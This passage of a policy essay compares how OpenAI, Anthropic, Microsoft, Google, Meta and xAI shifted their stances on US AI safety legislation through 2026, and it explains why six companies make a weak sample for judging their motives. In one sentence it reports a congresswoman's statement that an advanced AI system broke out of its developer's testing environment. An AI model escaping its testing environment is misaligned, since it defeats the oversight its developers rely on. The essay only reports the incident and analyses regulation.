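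Microsoft has a similar structure and a less consistent record. It stayed neutral on SB 1047. The following year, the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* included Microsoft and Meta, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The framework was a plan to lighten regulation and prevent a patchwork of state laws. In late 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen. Microsoft may have changed its mind in the fourteen months between the list and his statement, or Suleyman may want more regulation than the company's lobbyists do.

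xAI adds to the evidence that dependence on investors doesn't explain opposition to SB 1047, since it needed outside money and its owner backed the bill. Companies didn't simply copy their backers, either. Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon, Lovely reports, yet it ended up cautiously favourable to a bill that Google opposed. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and stayed neutral while OpenAI came out against the bill. Investors could still have had some influence. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Vox in 2023 that corporate incentives are "horrendously warped, including ours".

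### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Comparing the same company at different times avoids some of these difficulties, because its structure and most of its leaders stay the same. OpenAI changed more than Anthropic, and in several steps.

In March 2025 OpenAI wanted a voluntary federal scheme whose members, as Lehane told Insurance Journal (2025), "don't have to go through the state stuff". It was still trying to reduce its exposure a year later. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that the company backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would protect developers from lawsuits over harms such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless could avoid paying damages. Such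 a law also weakens a company's reason to support other safety rules, because it reduces the loss the company would bear.

By July 15 OpenAI had accepted much more. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that developers of the most capable systems should face clear requirements, including independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. He called many provisions in the draft that became the FRONTIER Act "thoughtful and worthy of support". Eight days later, Representative Erin Houchin said in the announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. So part of OpenAI's shift came before the public learned of the summer's worst incidents, though the company may have known about its own earlier.

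OpenAI's dislike of differing state laws hardly changed. In 2025 it wanted the federal government to override them, and in 2026 it wanted states to pass matching laws that Congress could later adopt, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". But OpenAI did change its view of how strict the uniform rules should be. As late as July, Lehane warned states against "mission creep" and said highly technical reviews were better left to federal experts. In September he endorsed SB 813, a California bill to designate private organisations qualified to assess AI risks, on the grounds that Congress had not acted. Anthropic had made the same argument for SB 53 a year earlier.

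Anthropic moved towards stricter rules, then away from them, then back. According to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), on June 10 it asked Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models, and not to override state laws unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law. In October its draft bill would have overridden state laws in return for a weaker federal system, and in November Amodei asked for stronger rules again.

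The timing is consistent with Anthropic having retreated in October on blocking models because it feared government power. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's models on June 12, two days after Anthropic published its proposal. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office, describes a letter in which four members of Congress, including Obernolte, asked what legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria the department had relied on. But Anthropic was also preparing its share offering between June and October, and it would have made the same retreat if it were concerned about investors. Neither reason explains the broad preemption, which Amodei has called a mistake.

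### What six companies can't show

Six companies is a very small sample for this kind of comparison. Suppose three of the six resist a bill. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so an irrelevant trait that exactly three of them share has a one in 20 chance of belonging to exactly the three that resist. Someone who checked ten such traits, each unrelated to the others, would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck.

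The traits also tend to occur together. The three companies that can fund AI from other businesses are also the three oldest and largest, and they have the most other products to protect. The six companies' interests aren't entirely separate either, since Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI and Google has a stake in Anthropic.

The developers also don't choose their positions independently. Altman endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, and five of the six signed the White House accord together. Once one company has endorsed a bill, a rival gets less attention for endorsing it too and may look worse if it refuses. If six companies make similar statements in one week, five of them may therefore be reacting to the first.

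Public positions are also an incomplete record of what companies lobby for. According to Lovely, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet while it was fighting SB 1047, so Anthropic was seeking amendments to a bill that its trade group wanted to stop. Federal lobbying reports list how much a company spends and which subjects it raises, but not what it asks for. OpenAI's paper on the EU's draft law and Anthropic's draft bill became public only because a journalist obtained them, and neither closely matched the company's public message.

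Many of the endorsements of 2026 have not faced a serious test either. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The new Congress will be more willing to pass such bills. Their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* puts the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every member voted, Democrats would still be up to 31 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

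### Which explanations the pattern weakens

The need for capital explains the differences least well, because companies that needed it and companies that didn't were on both sides of SB 1047. The simple claim that large companies welcome regulation also fits poorly. Google, Meta and Microsoft could most easily have paid the costs of SB 53, but Anthropic, which had far less revenue, was the first frontier developer to endorse it.

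Insincerity doesn't explain the whole industry's behavior. If every company's warnings were insincere, the companies that issue them should behave like Meta, but on the EU code they did not. OpenAI did resemble Meta on state law in 2025, however, so insincerity could still explain its position.

The comparison can't separate bias from honest disagreement, since in both cases executives believe their own objections. It also can't show whether new evidence, public anger or the approaching election did most to change OpenAI's position in 2026, because the evidence and anger were both growing as the election approached.

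The preference for federal law is easier to check. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all objected to separate state rules, and the FRONTIER Act would replace several of those rules with a single binding federal standard. A company that mainly objected to rules differing between states should have welcomed the bill, or at least said which parts needed changing. OpenAI has endorsed one important part of it, but the other three companies appear to have taken no public position on the bill. This suggests that at least some of their objection was to the rules themselves.
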